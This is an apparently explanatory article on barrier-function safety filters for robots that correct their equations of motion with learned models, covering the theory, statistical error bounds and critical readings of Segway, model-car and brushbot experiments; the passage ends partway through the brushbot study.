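# Robot experiments with barrier filters that use learned dynamics

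## What is a barrier filter, and where does learning enter it?

A barrier filter is software that sits between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The ordinary controller can be a hand-tuned feedback law, a path planner or a person with a joystick, and it does not need a safety proof. At every control step, the filter checks the incoming command against a safety requirement. It passes the command through unchanged if it meets the requirement, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. The requirement is based on a control barrier function, which Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced in 2014 for cruise control. Engineers have since applied the idea to walking robots, drones and teams of mobile robots.

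The test needs equations of motion so the filter can predict what a command would do before the motors carry it out. These equations are always somewhat wrong for a real machine. Since about 2019, several groups have used data from the robot to correct them and tried the corrected filters on hardware.

A barrier function, written h, is a function of the robot's state (its position, speed, tilt and so on) that is zero or positive exactly where the state counts as safe. For a cart that must not hit a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. For a two-wheeled Segway with a tilt limit of 15 degrees, one candidate is 15 minus the forward tilt. The states where h is at least zero make up the safe set, and a barrier violation occurs when h is below zero. Control theorists call the safe set forward invariant if every motion that starts inside it stays inside it, and in this literature "safe"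 means only that. A cart that starts in the safe set and never moves is therefore safe. If the barrier is set 30 centimetres short of the wall, a cart that crosses that line has violated it even without touching the wall.

### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that such a set is forward invariant if and only if h is not falling at any point on the set's edge. That is exact, but a controller can do little with it, since it permits anything at all until the robot reaches the edge. Some later methods went to the other extreme and required that h never fall anywhere, which would forbid the cart to approach the wall. The survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*, sets out the compromise now in general use:

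h' ≥ −α(h)

Here h' is the rate at which h changes in time, and α, the gain, is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. Under this inequality, called the barrier condition, h may fall no faster than α(h), and this limit shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. Often α(h) is kh, where k is a positive number. Suppose the cart takes speed commands and k is 1 per second. The cart may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is two metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away, and it must be stopped at the wall. A larger k lets it approach faster and slow down later.

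To turn the condition into a test on commands, the filter uses a model of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state and u the command. The term f(x) is what the robot does with no input (a Segway starts to fall over), and g(x) is how strongly the command acts. By the chain rule, h' is the slope of h with respect to the state, ∇h, multiplied by x'. At any given instant the state is fixed, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u, and finding the nearest acceptable command is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits to respect:

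minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where u_des is the command the ordinary controller asked for. With a single barrier and no limits on the input, the answer even has a closed formula.

The theorem behind barrier filters requires the function h to be continuously differentiable, with a nonzero slope on the edge of the safe set. At every state, some available command must satisfy the barrier condition. Then any controller that always satisfies the condition, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, keeps the robot in the safe set. Ames and colleagues stress that the same controller also drives a robot that has strayed outside back towards the set, which matters in practice because noise and modelling errors push robots out.

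Their 2018 Segway experiment shows what it takes to satisfy those premises on a real machine, with no learned correction to the dynamics. The survey describes it as the first test of barrier functions on a robot that cannot stand up unaided. The engineers kept only the chassis and motors of a Ninebot Segway and replaced the electronics. The robot's state consisted of forward speed, tilt and tilt rate. The motors took between −15 and +15 volts, and the tilt had to stay within π/12 radians (15 degrees) in either direction.

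The engineers computed the barrier h numerically because the obvious choices, 15 degrees minus the tilt and 15 degrees plus the tilt, don't account for the voltage limit or the limits set on speed (5 metres per second) and tilt rate (2π radians per second). A Segway tilted at 14 degrees and toppling fast satisfies both of those barriers, but there may be no permitted voltage that keeps it within 15 degrees. The engineers laid a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points over the state space and used a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation to find the states from which some permitted input can still keep the Segway within every limit. They then fitted a polynomial to that set and used it as h.

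The filter averaged 0.4 milliseconds per step on a small single-board computer. When the ordinary controller commanded a tilt that swung past 15 degrees, the Segway stayed within the limit with the filter on and exceeded it with the filter off, in one run of each. The engineers also had someone kick the Segway, which stayed up with the filter and fell without it.

### When the command acts through acceleration

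The obvious Segway barriers had another problem, which affects most robots. The cart above took speed commands, so a new command changed h' at once. Real motors produce forces and torques, which change speed only over time. If h is the distance to the wall and u is an acceleration, then h' is minus the current speed and doesn't depend on u. No command can therefore change whether the barrier condition holds at that moment.

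Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, consider a car that must keep a minimum gap to the car ahead. In the barrier condition for that gap, the follower's commanded acceleration is multiplied by zero, so the condition does not constrain it. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before the command appears. For a distance barrier, it is one with speed commands and two with acceleration commands. The quadratic program above works only for relative degree one, and Ames and colleagues acknowledge that the safety limits of robots typically do not meet this assumption.

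The usual repair is a higher-order condition. One builds a second function out of the first,

ψ = h' + k₁h

and then imposes the barrier condition on ψ instead, with a gain k₂ of its own: ψ' ≥ −k₂ψ. Since ψ contains the speed, ψ' contains the acceleration, and the filter has something to work with again. For a cart at distance p from the wall and approaching at speed v, the condition comes out as

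u ≤ k₁k₂p − (k₁ + k₂)v

With both gains set to 1, the cart must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder when it is two metres out and moving at 1.5 metres per second. With both gains at 3, it may still speed up. However, the higher gains can require much harder braking. At two metres, they allow a speed of up to 6 metres per second, and a cart at that speed must brake at 18 metres per second squared to satisfy the condition. Gains of 1 allow up to 2 metres per second, where the required braking is 2 metres per second squared. The formula does not account for the brakes' limits, so it can require more braking than they can provide.

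The higher-order condition protects only the states in which h and ψ are both non-negative, not the whole safe set. The cart therefore has to start slowly enough for its distance. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) restates this restriction for the general case. Xiao and Belta point out that choosing suitable gains can usually bring the starting state into the protected set, but not if the robot is already at the edge of the safe set and moving outward.

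Relative degree can also be undefined at isolated points. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives the example of a mass that takes acceleration commands and has to stay within a band. Any smooth h that is positive inside the band and zero at both ends must peak between them. At the peak, the slope of h is zero, so the command disappears from its second time derivative. Using two barriers, one for each end, avoids the problem.

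The alternative is to put speed into h from the start. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a simulated Segway with

h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − cθ'²)

where θ is the tilt, θ_e the tilt at which the machine balances, and c a weight on the tilt rate. The safe set is an ellipse in tilt and tilt rate, and the wheel torque acts on h' directly. It drops out when the tilt rate is exactly zero, but there h' is zero too, so the barrier condition holds anyway.

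### How model error gets in

Everything so far has used f and g as if someone knew them. What the designer has is a nominal model, the equations of motion written down before any learning, and the robot's true motion differs from it by a residual. Taylor and colleagues carry that difference through the chain rule and get

true h' = predicted h' + b(x) + a(x)·u

The term b(x) is the part of the error that does not depend on the command. A centre of mass slightly further forward than the drawings show would contribute to it. The term a(x)·u scales with the command, as when a motor delivers less torque per volt than its data sheet specifies. The sum b(x) + a(x)·u is the projected disturbance, the part of the model error that affects h', the rate of change of h. Even a large model error is excluded if it does not affect h'.

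The quadratic program enforces the barrier condition on the predicted rate, but the theorem applies only if the true rate satisfies it. If the projected disturbance is negative and the filter's command only just satisfies the condition on the predicted rate, the true rate is lower than the condition allows, and the theorem does not apply. Taylor and colleagues note that when a and b are unknown, it is impossible to verify whether a given command satisfies the condition. In simulation, they changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 per cent without updating the filter's model, and h fell below zero twice.

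How much harm an error does depends on its kind. In the earlier example of a cart with speed commands and k equal to 1, a drive that runs 20 per cent fast makes a equal to −0.2, and the cart breaks the barrier condition whenever the filter is at its limit. It still never reaches the wall, because the excess speed shrinks along with the permitted speed. If the drive is accurate but the floor slopes gently towards the wall, the cart drifts at 0.1 metres per second on top of whatever speed the filter allows. At h = 0 the filter permits no forward speed, but the cart keeps rolling. If the controller keeps asking to go forward, the pull back towards the safe set only balances the drift, and the cart comes to rest 10 centimetres over the line. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result, which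 is that a bounded projected disturbance leaves the robot in a larger set than the one its designer specified.

### Three uses of learning

One response is to learn only a and b. Taylor and colleagues used this method on a physical Segway. The computer records h during a run and differentiates it numerically, and a neural network fits the difference between the measured and predicted rates. The fitted terms are then added to the nominal prediction in the quadratic program. This approach leaves little to learn. Their Segway model has four state variables and one input, so the full model error consists of eight numbers at each state, while its effect on h consists of two. However, the correction is specific to one h, so a designer who changes the safe set has to fit it again.

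The method also assumes that an h that works for the nominal model works for the real robot, meaning that some command can always satisfy the condition. Taylor and colleagues argue that this follows if the real robot has the same actuation capability as the model. Learning still leaves a projected disturbance, with the network's errors in estimating a and b in place of a and b themselves, so any claim about the real robot depends on the size of those errors.

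A more ambitious approach fits the error in the full dynamics, and the filter then computes h' from the corrected model. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a 38-gram quadrotor in wind, and *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presented a fuller version. In the later paper, a neural network adds a learned term d(x) to the nominal equations. The filter uses the same term for every obstacle, but each obstacle has its own h. Distance barriers have relative degree two on a quadrotor, so the higher-order condition applies, and in general it depends on the network's derivatives as well as its output.

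The term d(x) depends only on the state and has no input-dependent part like a(x)·u. Leaving that part out is reasonable for wind but less so for a weak motor.

It is not always clear whether a filter counts as using learned dynamics. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter for a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, that estimates two numbers, the horizontal components of an outside force. The filter searches a grid of 250,000 candidate pairs for the one that best fits the last few moments of motion. This fits the dynamics only in a very narrow sense and is closer to estimating a parameter than to learning a function.

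Learning can also go into h itself, with the dynamics model left unchanged, because an h that respects every physical limit is hard to write by hand. The 2018 Segway illustrates this difficulty, and the polynomial fitted there was a modest form of learning h. *ORN-CBF* (2025) goes much further and trains a neural network to produce h from what the robot observes around it. The ground robot in its hardware tests kept a fixed textbook model, the Dubins car, which drives forward and has a minimum turning radius.

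The most relevant robot experiments here correct the dynamics, either through the rate of h or through the full equations of motion. Filters with a learned h and a fixed model serve as comparisons because they can fail in a different way. Even when their equations of motion are good enough, h may be positive at a state from which no command can prevent a collision. The approaches can also be combined. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics, the ordinary controller and the barrier together, but it lists transfer to hardware among its open problems.

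In one hardware run from a comparison case, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the learned h briefly dipped below zero. The filter brought it back up, and a physical safety margin around the robot prevented a collision in the meantime. Nobody had verified the barrier condition for the learned function.

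## What separates a verified bound from a tuned margin?

A barrier filter with a slightly wrong model can still keep a robot close to its safe set, as long as the model error stays below some limit. A simple formula gives how close the robot stays, but it requires a number for that limit, and the strength of any safety claim depends on where that number came from.

### How far an error can push the robot

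Let D be the largest size that the projected disturbance ever reaches. With α(h) = kh, the filter keeps the predicted rate of h at or above −kh, so the true rate satisfies

h' ≥ −kh − D

Now define z = h + D/k. Since D/k is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes z' ≥ −kz. This is the ordinary barrier condition with z in place of h. If z starts at or above zero, it stays there, which means that

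h ≥ −D/k

at all times. The robot may leave the safe set, but only into a strip of depth D/k, measured in units of h.

Taylor and colleagues call this property projection-to-state safety. It is a variant of input-to-state safety, which Kolathaya and Ames proposed in 2018. A robot is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some size, it stays in a set that contains the safe set and grows with the disturbance. This larger set consists of all states with h + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0, where ‖d‖ is the disturbance's largest size over time and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0.

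Input-to-state safety uses the error in the full equations of motion, whereas projection-to-state safety uses only the projected disturbance, which is the resulting error in h'. If a cart slides sideways along a wall at half a metre per second without getting closer to it, the error in the equations of motion is large but the projected disturbance is zero, so the cart stays in the original safe set. The projected version also suits learning, because halving the worst error in the predicted h' halves the depth of the strip.

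The theorem requires the error bound D to hold at every state for whatever command the filter issues there, because part of the error scales with the command. It also requires an acceptable command to exist, even in the strip outside the safe set.

A designer who doesn't want the robot in the strip at all can demand more of the predicted rate:

predicted h' ≥ −kh + D

The true rate is then at least −kh, and h never goes below zero. The right-hand side equals −k(h − D/k), so the stricter filter is the original with its barrier moved inwards by D/k. A margin of m metres therefore covers errors up to k × m metres per second, and anyone who picks a margin by hand is implicitly guessing D.

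### A cart with a 0.1 metre margin

The cart again takes speed commands, with k equal to 1 per second, and h is its distance in metres to a stop line in front of a wall. The cart moves towards the wall 0.2 metres per second faster than commanded, and the ordinary controller keeps outputting a forward speed. The commanded speed equals h at the filter's limit, so h' = −h − 0.2, and h settles at −0.2 metres.

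A correction of 0.15 metres per second, fitted to data from earlier runs, then reduces the error to 0.05 metres per second, and h settles at −0.05 metres. If the stop line is 0.1 metres short of the wall, the cart stops 0.05 metres from the wall.

Raising k to 4 would have done the same for the uncorrected cart, because 0.2/4 is also 0.05. But the filter would then let the cart approach at 4 metres per second one metre from the line, which leaves much less room for a slow drive or a late measurement.

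Now suppose the error grows to 0.4 metres per second when h is −0.05 metres. The correction removes only 0.15 metres per second, so 0.25 remains and h moves toward −0.25 metres, which is 15 centimetres behind the face of the wall. The cart hits the wall after about 0.3 seconds, at 0.15 metres per second. The margin had worked until then, but it covers remaining errors only up to 0.1 metres per second, and nobody had shown that the remaining error would stay below that.

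### Five grades of backing

Readers can judge a reported margin or error limit by asking where the number came from and when it was set. The answers fall into five grades.

| Grade | Where did the number come from? | When? | What it would look like for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody gave a number for the error left after learning | Never | The cart runs on the corrected model with the stop line at the wall |
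| Tuned margin | Trial or judgement | Before the run | An engineer picks 0.1 metres because it worked last time |
| After-the-fact bound | The largest error in the log of a run | After that run | The log shows errors up to 0.05 metres per second, so h can't have gone below −0.05 metres |
| Statistical bound | A formula applied to data, under stated assumptions | Before or during the run | The remaining error is below 0.08 metres per second with 95 per cent probability, if the assumptions hold |
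| Verified bound | A limit whose assumptions someone has checked for this robot | Before the run | An engineer surveys the whole floor, tests the drive at every speed, finds at most 0.25 metres per second of remaining error and moves the stop line to 0.25 metres from the wall |

The grade describes the evidence for a margin, not how safe the robot is in practice. A cart with a one-metre margin that somebody chose on a hunch may well be safer than a cart with a verified margin of 0.25 metres, but there is no way to tell from the size of the margin.

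A bound calculated after a run is easy to overrate because it comes from the same theorem as a verified bound. Taylor and colleagues took the worst projected disturbance from a finished Segway run and calculated how low h could have gone. Apart from measurement error, such a bound is correct for the run that produced it, and it is useful for showing how much learning reduced the error. However, the theorem requires a limit at every state, and a log covers only the states the robot visited. Taylor and colleagues leave methods for finding the worst case from data to future work. If an engineer uses the 0.05 metres per second from Monday's log as the allowance for Tuesday's run, it is a tuned margin unless some statistical argument connects the two days.

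A statistical bound counts as verified even if nobody has checked its assumptions, as long as they are stated and the numbers in the formula don't come from trial and error. Two kinds of statistical bound are common in work on learned dynamics.

### Gaussian-process confidence intervals

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger farther away. The user has to choose a kernel, a function that describes how closely the unknown function's values at two inputs are related. Most kernels have a length-scale, roughly the distance over which the unknown function can change appreciably.

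If e(x) is the model error to be learned, the bound has the form

|e(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

The hard part is β. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that the inequality holds for all inputs and after any number of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. Extreme values of the measurement noise must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. B is an upper limit on the norm of e in the chosen kernel's function space, which measures how large and how wiggly e is. The inputs may depend on earlier measurements, as they do when a robot's filter steers it using what it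 has already learned.

Earlier versions of the theorem had a larger β that was difficult to compute. Fiedler and colleagues report that control researchers commonly replaced it with a constant they chose themselves, which loses all the theoretical guarantees. By the test above, a filter with a hand-picked β has a tuned margin, even though it multiplies that β by a standard deviation computed from data.

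The calculated β need not be very large. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. With the correct kernel, every interval contained the whole function. For one common kernel, β averaged 4.20 when δ was 0.1 and 4.88 when δ was 0.0001, so a failure probability a thousand times smaller made the interval only about 16 per cent wider. However, a smaller δ protects only against unlucky noise, not against a wrong kernel or a wrong B.

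In the same experiments, the kernel was wrong when the true functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the regression assumed 0.5. Of the 50 functions, 13 then left their intervals more often than the guaranteed limit of once in 10,000 data sets. The formula did not reveal the error, since β was slightly smaller than before (4.64 instead of 4.88). For this kernel, assuming too short a length-scale leaves the theorem valid. Fiedler and colleagues also derive a bound that allows for a kernel error of known size. It contained every function, but its average width was about 95, on data whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

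Functions with a too-short length-scale produced no excess violations when they were generated in the more usual way, as sums of kernel functions. A simulation study that generates functions this way can therefore miss this failure.

In practice, people usually fit the length-scale to the data. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply in that case, because it takes the kernel as given. In *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, Liu and Kok (2025) still list dependence on tuned kernel settings among the limitations of most existing bounds.

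B is even harder to establish, because no finite set of measurements is enough. Between any two data points, the function could have a narrow spike that makes its norm arbitrarily high. B has to come from knowledge of the machine, and Fiedler and colleagues leave a systematic way of deriving B from such knowledge to future work.

A cautious engineer can choose a large norm limit B, but this widens the bound. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares Gaussian-process intervals with bounds that hold with certainty if the noise has a hard limit. In one noisy example with measurements on a grid, the best of the hard-limit bounds was 20 units wide on average. Doubling the assumed norm and noise limits widened it to 42 units and widened the Gaussian-process interval from 1,090 to 2,690. The narrower bound is still guaranteed only if the assumed norm limit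 is correct, so a formula without a probability in it isn't automatically a verified bound.

Learned intervals are useful because limits known in advance are often very loose. Fiedler and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring with a friction term known in advance only to lie between −7 and 7. An interval learned from 100 measurements let the controller use a much larger part of the state space, with a failure probability of at most 0.001 under the theorem's assumptions.

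Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a Gaussian-process interval in a barrier filter. For each command, the filter calculates the lowest h' in the interval, which must satisfy the barrier condition with a small reserve. If the interval is too wide, no command passes. The algorithm then briefly applies the command with the highest possible h', adds the resulting measurement to its data and tries again. Capone and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ if, among other conditions, it samples fast enough and B is known.

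Their evidence comes from simulations of cruise control and a quadrotor. They fitted the kernel settings to ten data points, the step that Fiedler and colleagues' theorem leaves out. In the runs they show in detail, they sampled every 10 microseconds, and at lower sampling rates some runs left the safe set.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no kernel and no function-space norm. It puts an interval around the output of any model, including a neural network, by looking at how wrong the model has been on data that it wasn't trained on. In the simplest version, the engineer freezes the model, collects n fresh measurements and sorts the n errors by size. The error limit D for the next prediction is

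D = the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 measurements and δ equal to 0.1, D is the 90th smallest error. If the rank comes out larger than n, D is infinite, so a 95 per cent interval takes at least 19 measurements.

If the new measurement is exchangeable with the n old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 99 old measurements, the chance that the new error is among the lowest 90 of the 100 is therefore 90 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines data as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition.

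The conformal guarantee covers less than the one for Gaussian processes. With probability 1 − δ, the Gaussian process inequality |e(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) holds everywhere and at all times simultaneously, while the conformal limit holds for one new prediction. A 90 per cent conformal limit therefore doesn't guarantee a 90 per cent chance of a safe run, because a filter that runs 100 times a second can average ten misses every second.

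A single miss may do little damage. If the error on the cart exceeds D by 0.2 metres per second for a hundredth of a second, h drops by about two millimetres. But model errors on robots tend to persist, and if the error exceeds D by the same amount for half a second, h drops by about eight centimetres.

The errors are also not exchangeable, because measurements taken a hundredth of a second apart resemble each other, and wind or a new floor surface changes the errors from one minute to the next. The filter can change them too, since a narrower interval lets the robot enter states where the model has no data.

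Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, adapt the method to drifting data. Each old error gets a weight between 0 and 1, for example ρ for the latest measurement, ρ² for the one before and so on, with ρ a little below 1. The new, unknown error counts as infinite and has weight 1. After dividing all the weights by their sum, one takes D as the smallest value such that errors up to D carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. The probability that the next error is within D is then at least

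1 − δ − Σ wᵢ · TVᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th old measurement after the division. TVᵢ is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1, and it measures how much the distribution of the whole list of errors changes when the i-th measurement and the new one trade places. For exchangeable data, every TVᵢ is zero and the full 1 − δ returns.

On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close. But the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this. The weights must be fixed in advance, and nobody can calculate the TVᵢ without knowing how the data drift. Barber and colleagues call the result meaningless if the subtracted sum is very large, and they advise using the method when the user has some prior idea of the drift.

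The sum can stay large for a while after a sudden change. Suppose a robot takes 100 measurements a second, ρ is 0.99 and the target is 90 per cent. The errors are independent, but they suddenly jump to a range that doesn't overlap with the old one. After 0.3 seconds, which is how long the cart took to reach the wall, old measurements still carry 73 per cent of the weight, and the guarantee is down to 17 per cent. It recovers to 54 per cent after one second and 85 per cent after three. With a smaller ρ, old measurements lose weight faster, but fewer measurements are left to estimate D from, so the interval gets wider. Pan and colleagues used weights of this form in the filter they flew in wind, but they state the full 1 − δ, without subtracting the sum.

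## What happened on Segways, cars and other wheeled robots?

Five hardware studies on ground robots put a learned correction to the equations of motion inside a barrier filter. In two of them, the barrier function h stayed above zero. In a third, a small robot that started with no model crossed its barriers several times. The other two instead measured prediction error on a Segway and path-following error on a model car. None of the five groups established beforehand how large the corrected model's error could be.

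### Learning between runs on a Segway

Taylor and colleagues collected their data in episodes because of a circularity. The learned terms are only reliable near states that appear in the data, and the states a robot visits depend on its controller. If a network trained on one controller's runs goes into a new controller, the robot may drive into states where the network is guessing. A bad guess can then take it further from the data. Each episode of their algorithm has four steps:

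1. Start the robot from a sampled initial state, run it with the current controller, and log the states, the commands and h.
2. Add the log to those of all earlier episodes.
3. Refit a and b, the two error terms in the rate of h, to the whole collection.
4. Build a filter from the refitted terms and blend its command with that of the original controller.

The blend is

u = (1 − w)·u_original + w·u_learned

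where w is a trust weight between 0 and 1 that never decreases from one episode to the next. Taylor and colleagues choose the weights by judgement. They took the idea of pooling the data from DAgger, an algorithm for training a controller to imitate an expert. DAgger asks the expert for the right action in every state the robot reaches. The Segway algorithm has no expert to ask.

The trust weights limit how fast the robot's behaviour can change, but that alone doesn't keep it safe. At a given state, h' depends linearly on the command, so the blended command gives the weighted average of the two rates. Suppose the original command makes h' fall short of the barrier condition by 0.4 per second and the learned command would just meet it. With a weight w of 0.25 on the learned command, the blend still falls short by 0.3 per second. A low weight protects the robot from erratic network output but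 leaves most of the error the network was meant to remove.

In simulation, Taylor and colleagues ran 10 episodes from different starting states on the Segway with the altered mass and electrical parameters. They used neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 units, and the weights grew linearly over the episodes. h stayed above zero with the final filter, but not with the uncorrected one.

The hardware test was simpler than the algorithm. The Segway had to follow a set profile of forward speeds, and the barrier function was

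h = ½(1 − cθ'²)

where θ' is the tilt rate and c a constant. This h limits only how fast the Segway tilts. A Segway that leans at 40 degrees and is hardly rotating counts as safe, so keeping the machine upright was the job of the ordinary controller.

Taylor and colleagues recorded three episodes using only the nominal model, then trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on the logs. They gave the networks full trust in the filter (w = 1) so that the change in behaviour would be easy to see. The plotted h drops below zero about three seconds into the run with the nominal model, but stays above zero throughout the run with the learned terms.

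In effect, the weights on the real Segway were 0, 0, 0 and then 1. Taylor and colleagues didn't refit the networks on data from the corrected filter, although such refitting was the reason for working in episodes. Their test is closer to ordinary regression on one batch of data, which they warn about in the same paper. It worked here, perhaps because the speed profile was apparently the same in training and in the test, so the Segway was less likely to reach unfamiliar states. They plot one run with the corrected filter and don't say how many they made.

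That is reasonable evidence that two small networks can remove enough of the model error to matter on a real machine. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so with a different speed profile, with a heavier payload or on a slope. Nobody quantified the remaining error.

### A bound from a finished run

The follow-up study on projection-to-state safety reports such a number for one run. Taylor and colleagues used a stricter barrier function this time, which kept both tilt and tilt rate inside an ellipse around the balance point. They set the ordinary controller to follow a tilt trajectory that, without a filter, would have quickly tipped the Segway out of the ellipse.

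After a series of training episodes, Taylor and colleagues ran the Segway once more with the learned terms in the filter. From this run's log, they calculated the projected disturbance twice, first as the error of the nominal prediction of h' and then as the error of the corrected prediction. For each, they took the largest value, D, and plotted the corresponding lower bound on h, −D/k. The bound for the corrected prediction was higher. They show the curves but give no numerical values in the text.

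The raised bound shows that the networks predicted h' better than the nominal model did, even at the worst moment of the run. The test was fair because the run came after training, so its data had not been used to train the networks. The measured h also stayed above the bound, which modestly supports the theory.

It doesn't show that the Segway stayed in its safe set, because −D/k is negative whenever there is any error. It also adds nothing about how low h went in that run, which is already in the same log.

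Both bounds come from a single run under the corrected filter, so the gap between them does not show how a Segway with learning compares to one without. An uncorrected filter would have issued other commands and taken the Segway through other states, where the nominal model might have been more or less wrong. Comparing the two filters would have required a second run with the learned terms switched off. The theorem also does not directly support the nominal model's bound, the lower of the two. It applies when the commands satisfy the barrier condition on the prediction in question, and in this run the filter enforced the condition only on the corrected prediction. The nominal model's bound holds here because it lies below the corrected model's bound.

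Taylor and colleagues also tested a more complicated barrier in a simulation that included input delay and sensor noise. The Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point, and h had no closed formula. At every time step, the computer simulated what would happen if a backup controller took over, and calculated h and its slope from the result. Learning raised the bound here too, so the method isn't limited to simple barriers.

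### A model car on rough ground

In *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), Fan, Nguyen and colleagues wanted the model to improve during the drive. They were motivated by a possible Mars mission in which a rover would have to cover about 10 kilometres in roughly 100 days, whereas rovers then averaged around 3 kilometres a year. The test vehicle was a one-fifth-scale radio-controlled car with a 48-centimetre wheelbase, a lidar to detect obstacles and a camera to estimate its position. It drove on sand, gravel and rocks in a simulated Martian landscape.

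For each state, the learned model outputs a mean m(x) and a spread σ(x). The controller subtracts the mean from its command to cancel the expected error. The barrier condition treats the remaining error as random noise of size σ(x), and becomes stricter where the spread is larger. Because the car takes acceleration commands, the condition for each obstacle applies to a combination of distance and closing speed of the same form as ψ above.

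The main test on hardware was to follow a figure of eight at 2 metres per second. Learning reduced the mean tracking error from 1.417 to 0.799 and the largest error from 6.003 to 2.310. The table gives no unit, but it is presumably metres. If so, even with learning, the car was off its path by more than its wheelbase on average.

Those numbers measure the learned model's first use, in the tracking controller, and provide little evidence about the barrier. The only hardware evidence for the barrier is one illustrated drive, in which the car slowed down and avoided an obstacle on its planned path. The filter placed a barrier at every point the lidar returned, and the solver kept up with the many constraints. The car's estimate of its own position drifted during the drive, which made the obstacle appear to move on the map. This did no harm, probably because a lidar measures obstacles relative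 to the car. Fan and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how many violations occurred, and they report no hardware run in which the car faced the obstacle without learning.

Fan and colleagues compared the filters in simulation, with a disturbance that slowed the car and pulled it to the right. A filter with the wrong model and no learning let the car cross the barriers. One with a fixed allowance for model error kept the car clear of them, but the car followed the path badly. With the learning filter, the car avoided the barriers and followed the path well. For the first 10 seconds, before there was enough data to train the network, the learning filter used a spread of 1.0 that the researchers had chosen in advance.

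A separate simulation tested three kinds of learned model, a Gaussian process and two types of neural network. In the second minute, the mean tracking error was 0.522 without learning and between 0.097 and 0.110 with it, so the choice of model hardly affected accuracy. However, the Gaussian process became too slow beyond 500 data points.

The paper contains a theorem that the car stays in the safe set with probability 1. Several of its premises are doubtful for the real vehicle:

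- The effect of the command on the motion, g(x), must be known exactly. On loose sand, the same steering angle can turn a car by very different amounts.
- The learned spread must account for all the error that remains after the correction. Fan and colleagues assume this "for simplicity". They fit the spread as if successive measurements were independent, and acknowledge that this isn't a faithful approximation.
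- The command must satisfy the barrier condition. The quadratic program in the paper is allowed to break it at a penalty, so that it always has a solution and the car at least brakes as hard as it can when a collision is unavoidable.

These engineering choices are reasonable, because a filter that returns no command when the car is too close to a rock would be worse than one that brakes late. But they mean that the probability of 1 applies only to an idealised car. The evidence for the physical car is a single successful stop.

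### A robot that starts with no model

In *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) went further and gave the filter no nominal model. A brushbot has two motors and stands on two brushes instead of wheels. The motors shake the brushes, which pushes the robot forward. How it moves depends on its body, the floor and how worn the brushes are, and no simulator was available.

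The experiment took place in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where researchers can operate robots remotely. Motion-capture cameras recorded the robot's position and heading every 0.3 seconds. The robot had to learn to drive to the centre of the arena while staying in a square that extended 1.2 units (presumably metres) from the centre in each direction. For the first 1,000 steps, or 300 seconds, it tried random commands, which the filter corrected using the model learned so far.

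Because the data came in steps, the barrier condition limited how much each barrier function could shrink per step. The limit was 10 per cent, for example from 0.5 to 0.45. Each side of the square had its own barrier function, and all four included the heading because a brushbot can't reverse. For the right-hand side, the function was the distance to the edge minus 0.1 times the angle between the robot's heading and the inward direction. A robot that faces straight outwards must therefore stay at least 0.31 units from the edge. At 20 centimetres, it violates the barrier although it is still inside the square.

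The learning rule was designed for a robot whose behaviour changes over time. The model is a weighted sum of simple functions. Each new measurement is compatible with a set of possible weights, and the update moves the current weights towards that set. If one choice of weights fits all the measurements, every update either brings the model closer to it or leaves the model unchanged. After a change in the robot, such as a worn brush, the weights start moving towards values that fit its new behaviour, without a reset.

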